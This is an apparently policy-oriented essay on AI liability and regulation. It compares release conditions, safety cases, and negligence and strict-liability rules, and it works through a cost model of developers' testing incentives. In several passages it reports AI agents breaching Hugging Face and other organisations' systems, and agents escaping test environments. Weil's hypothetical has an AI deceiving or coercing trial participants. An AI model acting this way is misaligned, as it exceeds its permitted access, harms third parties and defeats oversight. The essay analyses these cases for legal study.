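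If nobody understood a model, the developer would lose under a release condition, but the government would probably lose under the leaked draft. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs said the text did not include everything the company wanted in law, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

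In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, limits on using AI to build better AI, and limits on the pace of the whole industry (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Government could block a model's commercial release if it presented an unacceptable risk, and could also block training and internal use. A company can do harm with a model it has never released. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, for example, a condition that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

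Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation the new Democratic Congress passed.

The power to block models could also be abused, whoever holds it. Quartz reports that the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If a rule prohibited any model its developer did not "understand", a hostile official could use it against any frontier developer, because every frontier model would break it to some degree. This risk makes Anthropic's safeguards more reasonable, even if the leaked draft took them too far.

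### Safety cases and tests of understanding

None of these proposals would require developers to explain a model's internal workings before releasing it. The closest published idea is an earlier one from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. His *Towards Understanding-Based Safety Evaluations* (2023) suggested that developers should have to demonstrate, by any method they chose, that they understand their models, instead of showing only that the models behave well in tests. It listed properties that a good test of understanding would have, but Hubinger did not have such a test. In 2025, Amodei predicted that examining a model's internals would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its own most capable models.

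Requiring a *safety case* is a more developed version of the same demand. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are enough, and the regulator must accept the case before the installation may operate.

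Alder's safety case might begin with the claim that its model, when pharmacists use it, will recommend a dangerous dose less than once in a million conversations. That claim would rest on narrower ones: that Alder's tests cover the illnesses and kinds of conversation that matter, that the fix keeps failures below a stated rate, and that pharmacists catch most of the remaining errors. Each claim needs evidence. Interpretability evidence could support the claim about the fix by showing whether the model still keeps track of the kidney disease late in a long conversation. A reviewer could see which claim was weakest, and might accept the case for use by pharmacists but reject it for use by patients at home.

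In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe, even when people try to make it do so.
- The model might be able to, but outside controls would stop it.
- The model could get past the controls, but it can be trusted not to.
- Other AI systems that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

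A developer needs much less understanding to show that a model cannot design a weapon than to show that a capable model can be trusted. For the first, it mostly needs skilled testers who try hard to make the model do it and fail. For the second, it has to predict what the model would do in situations the model has never faced, and good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence of that. The first argument stops working as models improve, so a rule that required only a convincing safety case would demand more understanding of more capable models, and the legislature would not have to define "understanding".

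Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI developer with a launch date could easily make the same assumption about its model.

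### Chemicals, bank models and drugs

Other industries already have to produce evidence before they sell or use something. They differ in whether they have to explain it.

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it, with information about its properties and hazards, before selling it. The requirements increase with volume. At ten tonnes the company must also assess the substance's safety, and above a thousand it may have to supply costly long-term studies. Tonnage is a rough proxy for how many people a chemical will reach, much as computing power is for what a model can do.

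REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, mostly requires test results, so a company can report that a substance irritates skin without knowing how. To skip a test, the company can predict a chemical's properties from a similar chemical's results, but it must justify the comparison scientifically, because a small change in structure can greatly change toxicity. AI law could take the same approach. Illinois's SB 3444 would have let a developer skip new documents if it expected no material difference from an earlier model. A rule modeled on REACH would have required the developer to prove the similarity first.

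REACH also shows that a rule can be weaker in practice than its slogan. The European Chemicals Agency checks every registration for completeness but examines only a fraction in depth. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that roughly a third of the high-volume chemicals it had checked were on the market without required safety information.

American bank regulators put the duty on the model's user. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the quantitative models that banks use, for example, to estimate how many borrowers will default. A bank was to have each model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in it. The validators were to examine whether the model's design and assumptions were sound, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. If they found serious problems,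 the bank was to stop using the model or tightly limit its use. Of the three precedents, this one comes closest to requiring understanding, because a model needed more than a good record of predictions to pass validation.

The guidance allowed for models that a bank bought from someone else. If the seller kept the details secret, the bank was to obtain the seller's test results and rely more heavily on its own testing and monitoring. A hospital that bought Alder's model could do the same. But the approach protects only people who deal with a supervised institution, and a patient using a chatbot at home does not. Guidance also does not bind a bank in the way a statute does.

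Drug law is the best precedent for people who think that understanding is unnecessary. To approve a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration needs evidence that it is safe and substantial evidence that it works, normally from controlled trials. The agency does not need to know how the drug works. If nobody knows, federal rules require the label to state that the mechanism is unknown. Lithium has been used to treat bipolar disorder in the United States since 1970, and researchers still only partly understand why it helps. A legislator could reasonably ask why a language model should have to meet a higher standard than a drug.

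### Whether drug trials depend on causal knowledge

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparison with drugs is misleading. It accepts that regulators approve drugs with unexplained effects, but argues that every successful system of safety testing relies on a causal theory that connects the test to later use. In a crash test, the theory is that force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at 30. In drug trials, the theory comes from biology. Researchers know that body weight affects how a drug works, so they recruit patients of different weights and adjust the dose.

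They argue that no such theory exists for neural networks. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. The toy passes only because every dangerous request on the list happens to contain the word "help". A child who asks for bomb-making instructions without using that word gets them. Because nobody knows which features of a request the model responds to, nobody can choose a representative set of requests. They conclude that regulators cannot obtain assurance in advance and should require human oversight wherever a malfunction would be grave and warning labels elsewhere.

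Lithium supports part of this view. Doctors don't know how it affects mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they check kidney function and measure the level in the blood. Doctors can therefore know a lot about what makes a patient likely to be harmed even when a drug's mechanism is unknown. Alder knows much less about what makes a conversation likely to go wrong.

The argument goes too far when it treats causal theory as the only way to draw conclusions about real use from tests. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the drug, so the two groups should be similar even in respects that nobody has thought of. Random sampling can do something comparable for a model. If Alder drew 3,000 conversations at random from real use and found no dangerous dose in any of them, it could say with 95 per cent confidence, without any theory of the model, that the true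 rate was below about one in 1,000. The estimate would hold only while people kept using the model in the same way, and it would be of little use for predicting how often an attacker could cause the rare failure on purpose. So the argument is strong for weapons and deliberate misuse, but much weaker for ordinary errors in ordinary use.

Passing a harder crash test also does not always make a car safe in milder crashes. In the 1990s, some airbags in American cars killed children and small adults in low-speed collisions, even though the cars had passed a government test at higher speeds with a dummy the size of an average man. But engineers could find out why, weaken the airbags, and add tests with smaller dummies. Stanovsky and colleagues similarly write that accidents with cars and drugs lead scientists to correct their theories. The strongest argument for understanding may be that it lets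 people learn from a failure, even one it could not have prevented.

They also cite thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, as a failure of advance regulation. In the United States, such regulation was closer to a success. The law then allowed a company to sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better safety evidence, and the drug never went on general sale. She did not know that it harmed foetuses, but the law allowed her to refuse because the company had not shown it was safe. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval for drugs. The deadline in the CAISI proposal would create roughly the same rule for AI.

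### Whether a mandate is premature

In 2025 Amodei opposed requiring companies to examine their models' internals. He wrote that the science was so young it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, and thought that until then companies should only have to disclose how they used it.

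By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had favoured transparency first because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed them. He now thought the risks had arrived, and cited Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find security flaws in software. He compared models to aircraft, which a government agency must certify before they carry passengers.

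He changed his mind because the evidence of danger became clearer. He did not argue that researchers could now explain models well enough for a legal test, so his earlier objection still applies to a law that requires interpretability evidence, though he no longer makes it against mandatory testing. Such evidence also would not settle the matter by itself. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that problems within interpretability research prevent very confident conclusions.

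Supporters can reply that if nobody can yet say what adequate understanding of a dangerous model would look like, that may be a reason to delay the model rather than the rule. This is persuasive if the danger is severe and waiting would do little harm. But delaying a model that could speed up medical research may also lead to deaths. A legislature could avoid the choice for now by letting developers decide how to show that a model is safe, as in a safety case, and requiring interpretability evidence only for claims that tests cannot support.

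### Opaque systems that work better

Bathaee's objection to minimum transparency standards would remain even if the science matured, because the system that people understand best may not be the one that works best. Suppose a simple dosing program that a pharmacist can check line by line makes four serious errors in 10,000 recommendations, and an opaque model makes one. A rule that permitted only the simple program would harm three more patients in every 10,000.

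In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for many high-stakes decisions based on structured data, such as criminal records, simple models can be about as accurate as opaque ones. A transparency standard would sacrifice little accuracy in those cases and might push companies towards systems that are easier to check. But nobody has built a simple, readable program that converses like a frontier model, so requiring full transparency of language models today would amount to prohibiting them.

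Bathaee's point is strongest where people can count the errors. The hospital can compare four errors with one because it has seen thousands of recommendations. It could not compare two models' chances of helping to start an epidemic this way, because a good average record is almost no evidence about an event that has never happened. A release condition limited to catastrophic risks would avoid most of his objection. It could still hold back a useful model, since the best available medical assistant might also help people make weapons.

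### Small and open-weight developers

A large company can spread the cost of evaluators and safety engineers over billions of dollars in sales, but the same cost might keep a small company from releasing a model at all. Strict conditions could therefore protect the biggest developers from competition, and some of those developers are helping to write the rules.

The proposals limit the burden on small companies mainly through thresholds. Anthropic's framework applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Almost every start-up is exempt. If training becomes cheaper, a small company could build a dangerous model below the threshold, so Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Costs can also be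 shared. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, companies that register the same chemical generally have to submit their data together and split the cost, and small businesses pay lower fees. Similarly, firms that build on the same underlying AI model could share a safety case for it and add only the part that concerns their own use.

A strict release condition would be harder to meet for developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights for anyone to download. They cannot monitor how people use the model, block a customer or recall the model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Of the four arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe, these developers cannot use the one about outside controls, and the one about trust weakens as soon as someone modifies the model. That leaves mostly the argument that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The condition could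 therefore end open publication of the most capable models. Its supporters might answer that it would only reflect a real difference in risk.

If the rule left no capable model open, however, fewer people could produce the understanding it requires, because outside researchers need access to a model's weights to study how it works. Amodei has urged academics and independent researchers to take up this research, much of which does not need huge computing resources. The Illinois Act's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to someone mainly for research or evaluation. A release condition with the same definition would partly solve the problem by letting a developer share its weights with researchers while it was still trying to show that the public could safely have them.

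## The view that developers should pay for harm whatever they knew

The patients who got bad advice from Alder's and Birch's models have the same injury and hospital bill. If they sue for negligence, their chances of recovering the money depend on what each developer knew or should have found out. Under strict liability, each patient has to prove only that the model's advice caused the injury.

The rule has a long history. In 1860 a Lancashire mill owner, John Rylands, hired contractors to build a reservoir. He did not know that there were old mine shafts underneath. The water burst through them and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made Rylands pay, although he had not been careless himself. The court held that anyone who brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped had to keep it in at his own risk.

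A court can apply this rule even when nobody can explain the model. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of gasoline broke loose from a truck in Washington State, and a 17-year-old driving another car died in the fire. The state's highest court imposed strict liability, partly because such a fire tends to destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A developer's records usually survive an accident, but they may not show why the model failed, so the victim may also struggle to prove that the developer was careless.

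Strict liability is also better than negligence law at limiting how widely a company sells a dangerous product. Suppose Alder takes every precaution a court could ask for, and its model still causes $8 million of injuries a year among people who use it at home. Sales to these users bring in $5 million of profit a year. Under negligence, Alder owes nothing and keeps selling. Under strict liability, it would lose $3 million a year on home users, so it would probably sell only to pharmacists until it could reduce the errors. This is a good result unless home users gain much more from the model than they pay for it. If the model also spares them $20 million of illness a year, the public loses when Alder withdraws, which is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring negligence.

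### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts developed the idea behind *Rylands* into a doctrine about abnormally dangerous activities. In the American Law Institute's current version, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting is the standard example. A demolition company that cracks a neighbour's foundations must pay for the damage, no matter how carefully it set the charges.

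*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows why judges keep the category small. A rail car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago, and the railway sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. He thought strict liability belonged where care was not enough and the only way to prevent accidents might be to move the activity elsewhere or do less of it.

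By that reasoning, the dosing flaw probably falls outside the doctrine, because some tests of long conversations would have caught it. The case for applying the doctrine is stronger for frontier models that act on their own. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that witnesses at a September 2026 Senate hearing mostly agreed such systems would advance beyond their developers' control, even inside test environments.

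The requirement that the activity not be in common usage is harder to meet. The Institute's commentary treats electric wires and gas mains as common, even where a single company runs them, because most households are connected to them. A judge could easily treat chatbots the same way, even though only a few companies train frontier models. The doctrine also covers only physical harm, so it would not help a company whose data an AI agent had stolen.

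### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil set out the fullest case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably do what their developers intend. A developer can therefore take all the care that current science allows and still expose the public to a serious risk, and negligence law would not make it pay for the resulting harm.

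Ordinary damages would still give developers little financial reason to reduce the risk of the worst outcomes. If a model caused a disaster that killed millions of people, no company or insurer could pay for it, and there might be no working court to order payment. Weil calls such risks uninsurable.

Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The harm is limited, perhaps because the system had modest goals or was bad at hiding what it did. But its developer probably could not have been confident that the failure would be so mild, and Weil thinks the developer should pay for the greater risk it took.

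Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion. If the same problem is likely to cause 20 smaller accidents, courts could add $50 million to the damages in each, and the developer would expect to pay the full $1 billion. It would then have reason to spend up to $500 million on a fix that halved both the disaster risk and the number of accidents.

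A developer could try to avoid the extra damages with a patch that prevented the small accidents but left the larger danger in place. Weil would concentrate these damages on injuries that could have been prevented by precautions that also reduce the uninsurable risk. Alder would owe little or nothing extra for the dosing flaw, because fixing it would not make a catastrophe less likely. A developer whose agents escaped from a test environment might owe a great deal.

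The weakest part of the proposal is that someone would have to estimate the risk. If the jury in the example believed an expert who put the chance of disaster at one in 100, the extra damages in each case would rise from $50 million to $5 billion. Two experts could both be competent and disagree this much, because no such disaster has ever happened and they would have no record to check their estimates against.

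American law also presents obstacles to Weil's proposal. Most states would first have to stop requiring malice, recklessness or something similar for punitive damages, as Weil proposes. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a patient's injuries came to $2 million, an extra $50 million would be 25 times the compensation. The Court later held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that jurors may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. A legislature could authorise Weil's damages more clearly, perhaps by calling them a charge for risk, but it could not override constitutional limits.

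### Model legislation for catastrophes

An advocacy group has drafted a narrower version. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused one of the following, in a single event or over 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
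- significant disruption of critical infrastructure; or
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not argue in its defense that its model had acted unexpectedly or "acted on its own". If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and the developers would then split the cost according to each one's part in causing the harm. Contracts that made other businesses cover a frontier developer's liability would be void.

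The model bill uses the same thresholds for deaths and property damage as Illinois's SB 3444, but above them it imposes strict liability, whereas SB 3444 would have limited liability. Both drafts leave smaller accidents to ordinary law, so under the model bill a victim's case would become easier once the death toll reached 100. The Future of Life Institute defends the rule partly by arguing that victims cannot prove carelessness when they cannot get the evidence held inside a laboratory, but that argument applies equally to an accident that kills two people.

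Product liability goes less far. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act in 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary describes it as applying product liability to AI. Attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue developers under the act. Bexis (2025), a product liability blogger, lists four grounds: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous. A plaintiff suing on the last ground would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove the defect. Proving the defect could take most of the trial if the model gives different answers to the same question.

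### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

Congress became more interested in liability after AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves using other software, began breaking into computers. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon disclosed that its own had entered three organisations' systems during security evaluations. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company is liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, when no person told the agent to break in. Most offences under the Act require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. Victims can sue violators under the Act, but not over negligently designed software.

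Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to amend it. On 1 October they announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to hold operators and developers liable for hacking incidents, according to Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried. The liability would be both civil and criminal, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports. The most detailed account comes from Taiwan, where 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives these terms:

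- A developer is liable if it did not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.
- An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, is liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general may prosecute both.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan differently, with developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The difference could decide a case against a company like Birch if it released an agent without checking whether it could hack, because a jury could more easily find that Birch should have known about the danger than that it had been reckless. The bill would not impose strict liability under either description, since a developer with reasonable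 safeguards would owe nothing. Murphy said that executives could go to prison, which would be severe because criminal law seldom imprisons people for what they merely should have known.

Within a week, on 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes a draft meant to ease claims for damages.

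Third parties need this help more than customers do. A hospital attacked by an agent may have no contract with the agent's developer, and courts may doubt that the developer owed it any duty. But Congress could make lawsuits easier without imposing strict liability. It could create a right to sue and still require proof of negligence, or it could make the developer prove that it had been careful. The CLAIM Act would belong in the same class as Weil's proposal only if it made the developer pay regardless of fault.

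### The hearing of 30 September

The day before Hawley and Murphy announced their bill, a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Hawley argued that an agent is a product, and that those who make one recklessly should be held responsible if it shuts down a hospital's emergency room or a bank. Supporters of liability said it would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

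Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further than Hawley. He told the senators that laws against hacking could be of limited use because they often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human defendants. He recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyberattack involving AI causes serious physical injury or death. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's network and a patient died, the family would not have to prove fault. For other losses, he suggested letting victims sue under the hacking law.

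Ohm also praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations, and said that state tort law could already hold AI companies to account. That somewhat weakens the case for a new statute. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, similarly argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can provide much of the accountability needed. OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits in August over ChatGPT's alleged part in deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. But lawsuits take years, and each one settles the law of one state at most.

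The main argument on the other side was competition with China. Republican Senators Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States must keep developing AI and not fall behind. President Trump also favoured restraint in regulating AI. The day before the hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding" but which give an injured patient no legal claim for medical costs.

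The argument about China has some force, but it applies to any expensive rule and does not favour negligence over strict liability. In principle, liability would also apply to Chinese companies whose models hurt people in the United States. Collecting from a company with no American assets would be difficult, however, so American developers might bear more of the cost in practice.

### Whether the harm has to be predictable

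Bathaee argued that strict liability presupposes some ability to predict harm. A blasting company knows roughly what damage to expect, so it can move the charges, raise its prices or buy insurance. If the creator of an opaque system cannot predict what the system will do, strict liability cannot guide its precautions in the same way, and may just discourage companies that couldn't afford to pay for unexpected harm.

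Courts have shared some of this concern. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped into a borehole more than a mile away and made the water unfit to supply. The House of Lords held that the *Rylands* rule applied only to foreseeable kinds of damage, and the tannery won because nobody could have foreseen such damage when the spills happened. The American Law Institute's test also requires a foreseeable risk. Under both versions of the doctrine, ignorance can therefore excuse a defendant in some cases. The Future of Life Institute's model bill tries to prevent this by ruling out unexpected behaviour as a defence.

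For most AI accidents, however, the developer doesn't need to predict the particular failure. A medical model will sometimes recommend the wrong dose, and after a few months of real use Alder can estimate how often, much as a bus company can budget for crashes without knowing which bus will crash. Alder can also respond to liability for failures it can't explain, for example by selling the model to fewer people or paying for research into why the failures happen. Bathaee himself would impose strict liability in especially dangerous settings, so he and Weil disagree mainly about how much of AI is that dangerous.

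The objection is much stronger for events with no history. Alder could learn almost nothing from its months of records about its model's chance of helping to start an epidemic. Strict liability would still give Alder reason to be cautious, but it would have no good way to tell how much to spend on caution.

### Bankruptcy and insurance

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion has too little reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster. This problem arises whatever the developer knows, and it affects every rule that relies on damages, though it can affect strict liability more than negligence.

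The punitive damages Weil proposes would partly solve this problem by making the developer pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still can. They work only if smaller accidents come first, and a series of very large awards could bankrupt the developer. Weil also wants legislatures to require liability insurance. An insurer that stood to lose billions would inspect the developer's safety work, refuse to cover some releases and charge more for others.

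Poor understanding of models would still be a problem under this rule, because insurers would have to price the risk. They usually rely on past claims, and frontier models have a short history. A flaw in a model exists in every copy, so many policyholders could also suffer the same loss at once. Late in 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought regulators' permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

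Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Since 1957, the federal Price-Anderson Act has required the owners of American reactors to carry insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Their liability stops there, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses. Cristian Trout proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance for frontier developers. A shared fund would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety work. But reactors are fairly alike and federal inspectors visit them constantly, so reactor owners have a better idea of the risk they are sharing than AI developers would.

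Insurers would also reward testing, even under a rule that formally ignores it. Alder could show an insurer its test results and ask for a lower premium, but Birch would have no results to show.

### Open models and new companies

Strict liability is especially hard on developers of open-weight models, who can't recall a model once it's released and often earn little or nothing from its use. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold them liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that other people had modified. The foreseeability requirement makes knowledge relevant again, since a developer could argue that nobody would have expected a particular modification. A careful developer might still decide that five years of liability for other people's modifications is too great a risk.

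Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that the rule could curtail open-source development and push AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer that pays whenever a hospital uses its model badly might prefer to run the medical service itself, so that it could control how the model is used and keep the revenue. Small companies would then lose both a supplier and a market. The model bill is meant to avoid this by exempting start-ups, universities and businesses that build on someone else's model. A start-up that trained a frontier model would presumably lose the exemption.

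Heavy liability of any kind discourages small companies and open releases. A negligence rule with a demanding standard of care and large awards would do so even if every developer understood its models perfectly. Strict liability makes the problem worse because a small company cannot avoid liability by meeting the standard of care.

### Whether the people who misuse a model should pay instead

When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the criminal is the obvious person to blame. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* makes this argument about financial markets. It warns that regulators and plaintiffs would pursue AI providers because they are prominent and can pay, so the providers would have to cover what the lawbreakers owe. It cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks full liability for every kind of output would probably bankrupt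 providers.

This objection is convincing for a trader who uses a chatbot to draft a misleading statement. The trader chose to lie, usually has money, and is easy to find. The objection is less convincing for an anonymous attacker. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described a model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network. More than 2,800 attempts to break in with login details followed. If the utility can't identify the attacker, it bears the whole loss under a rule that only misusers pay. LawAI, a research institute, told Senate leaders that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse, and suggested strict liability for some harm that people cause with stolen or openly released weights.

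The developer and the attacker can both be liable, and a developer that pays the victim could claim the money back from the attacker. That claim will often be worthless, but the developer can at least make the next attack harder. In the Hugging Face breach, there was no outside attacker to sue. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part, according to 葉, and nobody outside the company had set them to work.

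Like the objection about bankruptcy, this one does not depend on what the developer understood. Someone could hold that only the criminal should pay even if the developer had predicted the crime in detail, though few people would.

### Where knowledge still matters

Under strict liability, Alder owes the hospital bill with or without its report on the dosing flaw. This removes much of the legal risk of looking for dangers. If Alder finds and repairs a flaw, it also avoids paying compensation for every injury the repair prevents.

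The report still matters if the patient asks for punitive damages, just as an owner's knowledge matters in many dog-bite cases. Alder's lawyers would have to explain why it released a model with a fix that sometimes failed. Birch's lawyers could point out that nobody at the company had known of any flaw. Either company would have to pay the hospital bill, but Alder might also owe punitive damages. Birch could owe them only if the patient showed that it had consciously ignored the risk of not testing.

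A legislature could keep test results out of such claims, and it could also adopt Weil's proposal, under which Birch could owe punitive damages based on the size of the risk even if it did not know about the risk. But those damages apply to catastrophic dangers, and jurors would still need evidence of how large the danger was when the developer released the model. If the developer had tested for that danger, its results would be some of the best evidence.

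## When a firm gains by not testing

A developer gains by not testing its model if the cost of testing, including anything it would have to pay because of the results, is more than it would owe after releasing the model untested.

Suppose Birch is about to release a model that has a hidden flaw with probability 0.2. If left unrepaired, the flaw will cause $50 million of harm on average. A test costs $2 million and always finds the flaw if there is one. A repair costs $10 million and removes the flaw, but Birch has to find it first.

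If Birch tests, it pays $2 million for the test and has a one in five chance of paying another $10 million for repairs, for an average of $4 million. Without a test, the expected harm is one fifth of $50 million, or $10 million. Counting everyone's costs, testing saves $6 million on average.

### Birch's choice under each rule

If a firm is liable only for dangers it knows about, Birch pays nothing to release the model untested and $4 million to test it. Birch therefore does not test, and its users bear the $10 million. Making the test free would not change this, because Birch would still have a one in five chance of finding a flaw it had to repair, so testing would still cost it $2 million on average.

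Under strict liability, Birch compares $10 million with $4 million, and tests.

Negligence falls between these two. Suppose the courts make Birch pay with probability *q* when an untested model causes harm. Some victims will not sue, some will fail to find an expert, and some juries will decide that skipping the test was reasonable, so *q* may be well below 1. Not testing then costs Birch 10*q* million dollars on average, so it tests only if *q* is more than 0.4.

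Higher damages can make up for a low *q*. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the general formula, which is to multiply damages by 1/*q* when an injurer pays only with probability *q*, so that its expected liability equals the harm. If *q* were 0.25, courts would have to award four times the harm. A smaller increase would make Birch test, since any award above 1.6 times the harm brings its expected liability over $4 million. But Shavell warns that when courts sometimes misjudge who was negligent, larger damages can lead careful firms to spend too much on precautions.

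A safe harbour can lead to a higher total cost than no testing. If publishing test results removes Birch's liability and the law does not require a repair, Birch spends $2 million on the test, publishes the results and repairs nothing. The expected harm is still $10 million, so the total cost rises to $12 million. Publication could reduce that total if users read the results and protected themselves. They would have to prevent a fifth of the harm to offset the cost of the test, and four fifths to match the total cost with a repair.

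With a release condition, Birch has to test the model and make any repairs before selling it. This costs $4 million on average, so Birch goes ahead only if it expects to earn more than that. If the law instead required Birch to demonstrate that it understood the model, and this cost $9 million rather than the $2 million for testing, the average cost including repairs would be $11 million, more than the harm prevented. For a flaw of this size, the demonstration is worth requiring only if it costs less than $8 million. The limit would be far higher for a flaw that could cause an epidemic.

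The table shows these results in millions of dollars. The last column is the total cost of testing, repairs and harm. It excludes compensation because that only moves the cost of the harm from the victim to Birch.

| Rule | Birch's cost without a test | Birch's cost with a test | What Birch does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for known dangers only | 0 | 4 | Does not test | 10 |
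| Negligence, *q* = 0.3 | 3 | 4 | Does not test | 10 |
| Negligence, *q* = 0.6 | 6 | 4 | Tests and repairs | 4 |
| Strict liability | 10 | 4 | Tests and repairs | 4 |
| Strict liability, with immunity for publishing tests | 10 | 2 | Tests and publishes, but does not repair | 12 |
| Release condition | Cannot release | 4 | Tests and repairs | 4 |

### A repair that leaves some risk

Alder's fix for the dosing flaw worked in most conversations but not all. Suppose the repair in the example also leaves a tenth of the risk. A model that had the flaw then causes $5 million of harm on average after repair. Only one model in five has the flaw, so this raises the average cost of testing by $1 million, to $5 million. That is still much less than the $10 million of average harm without testing.

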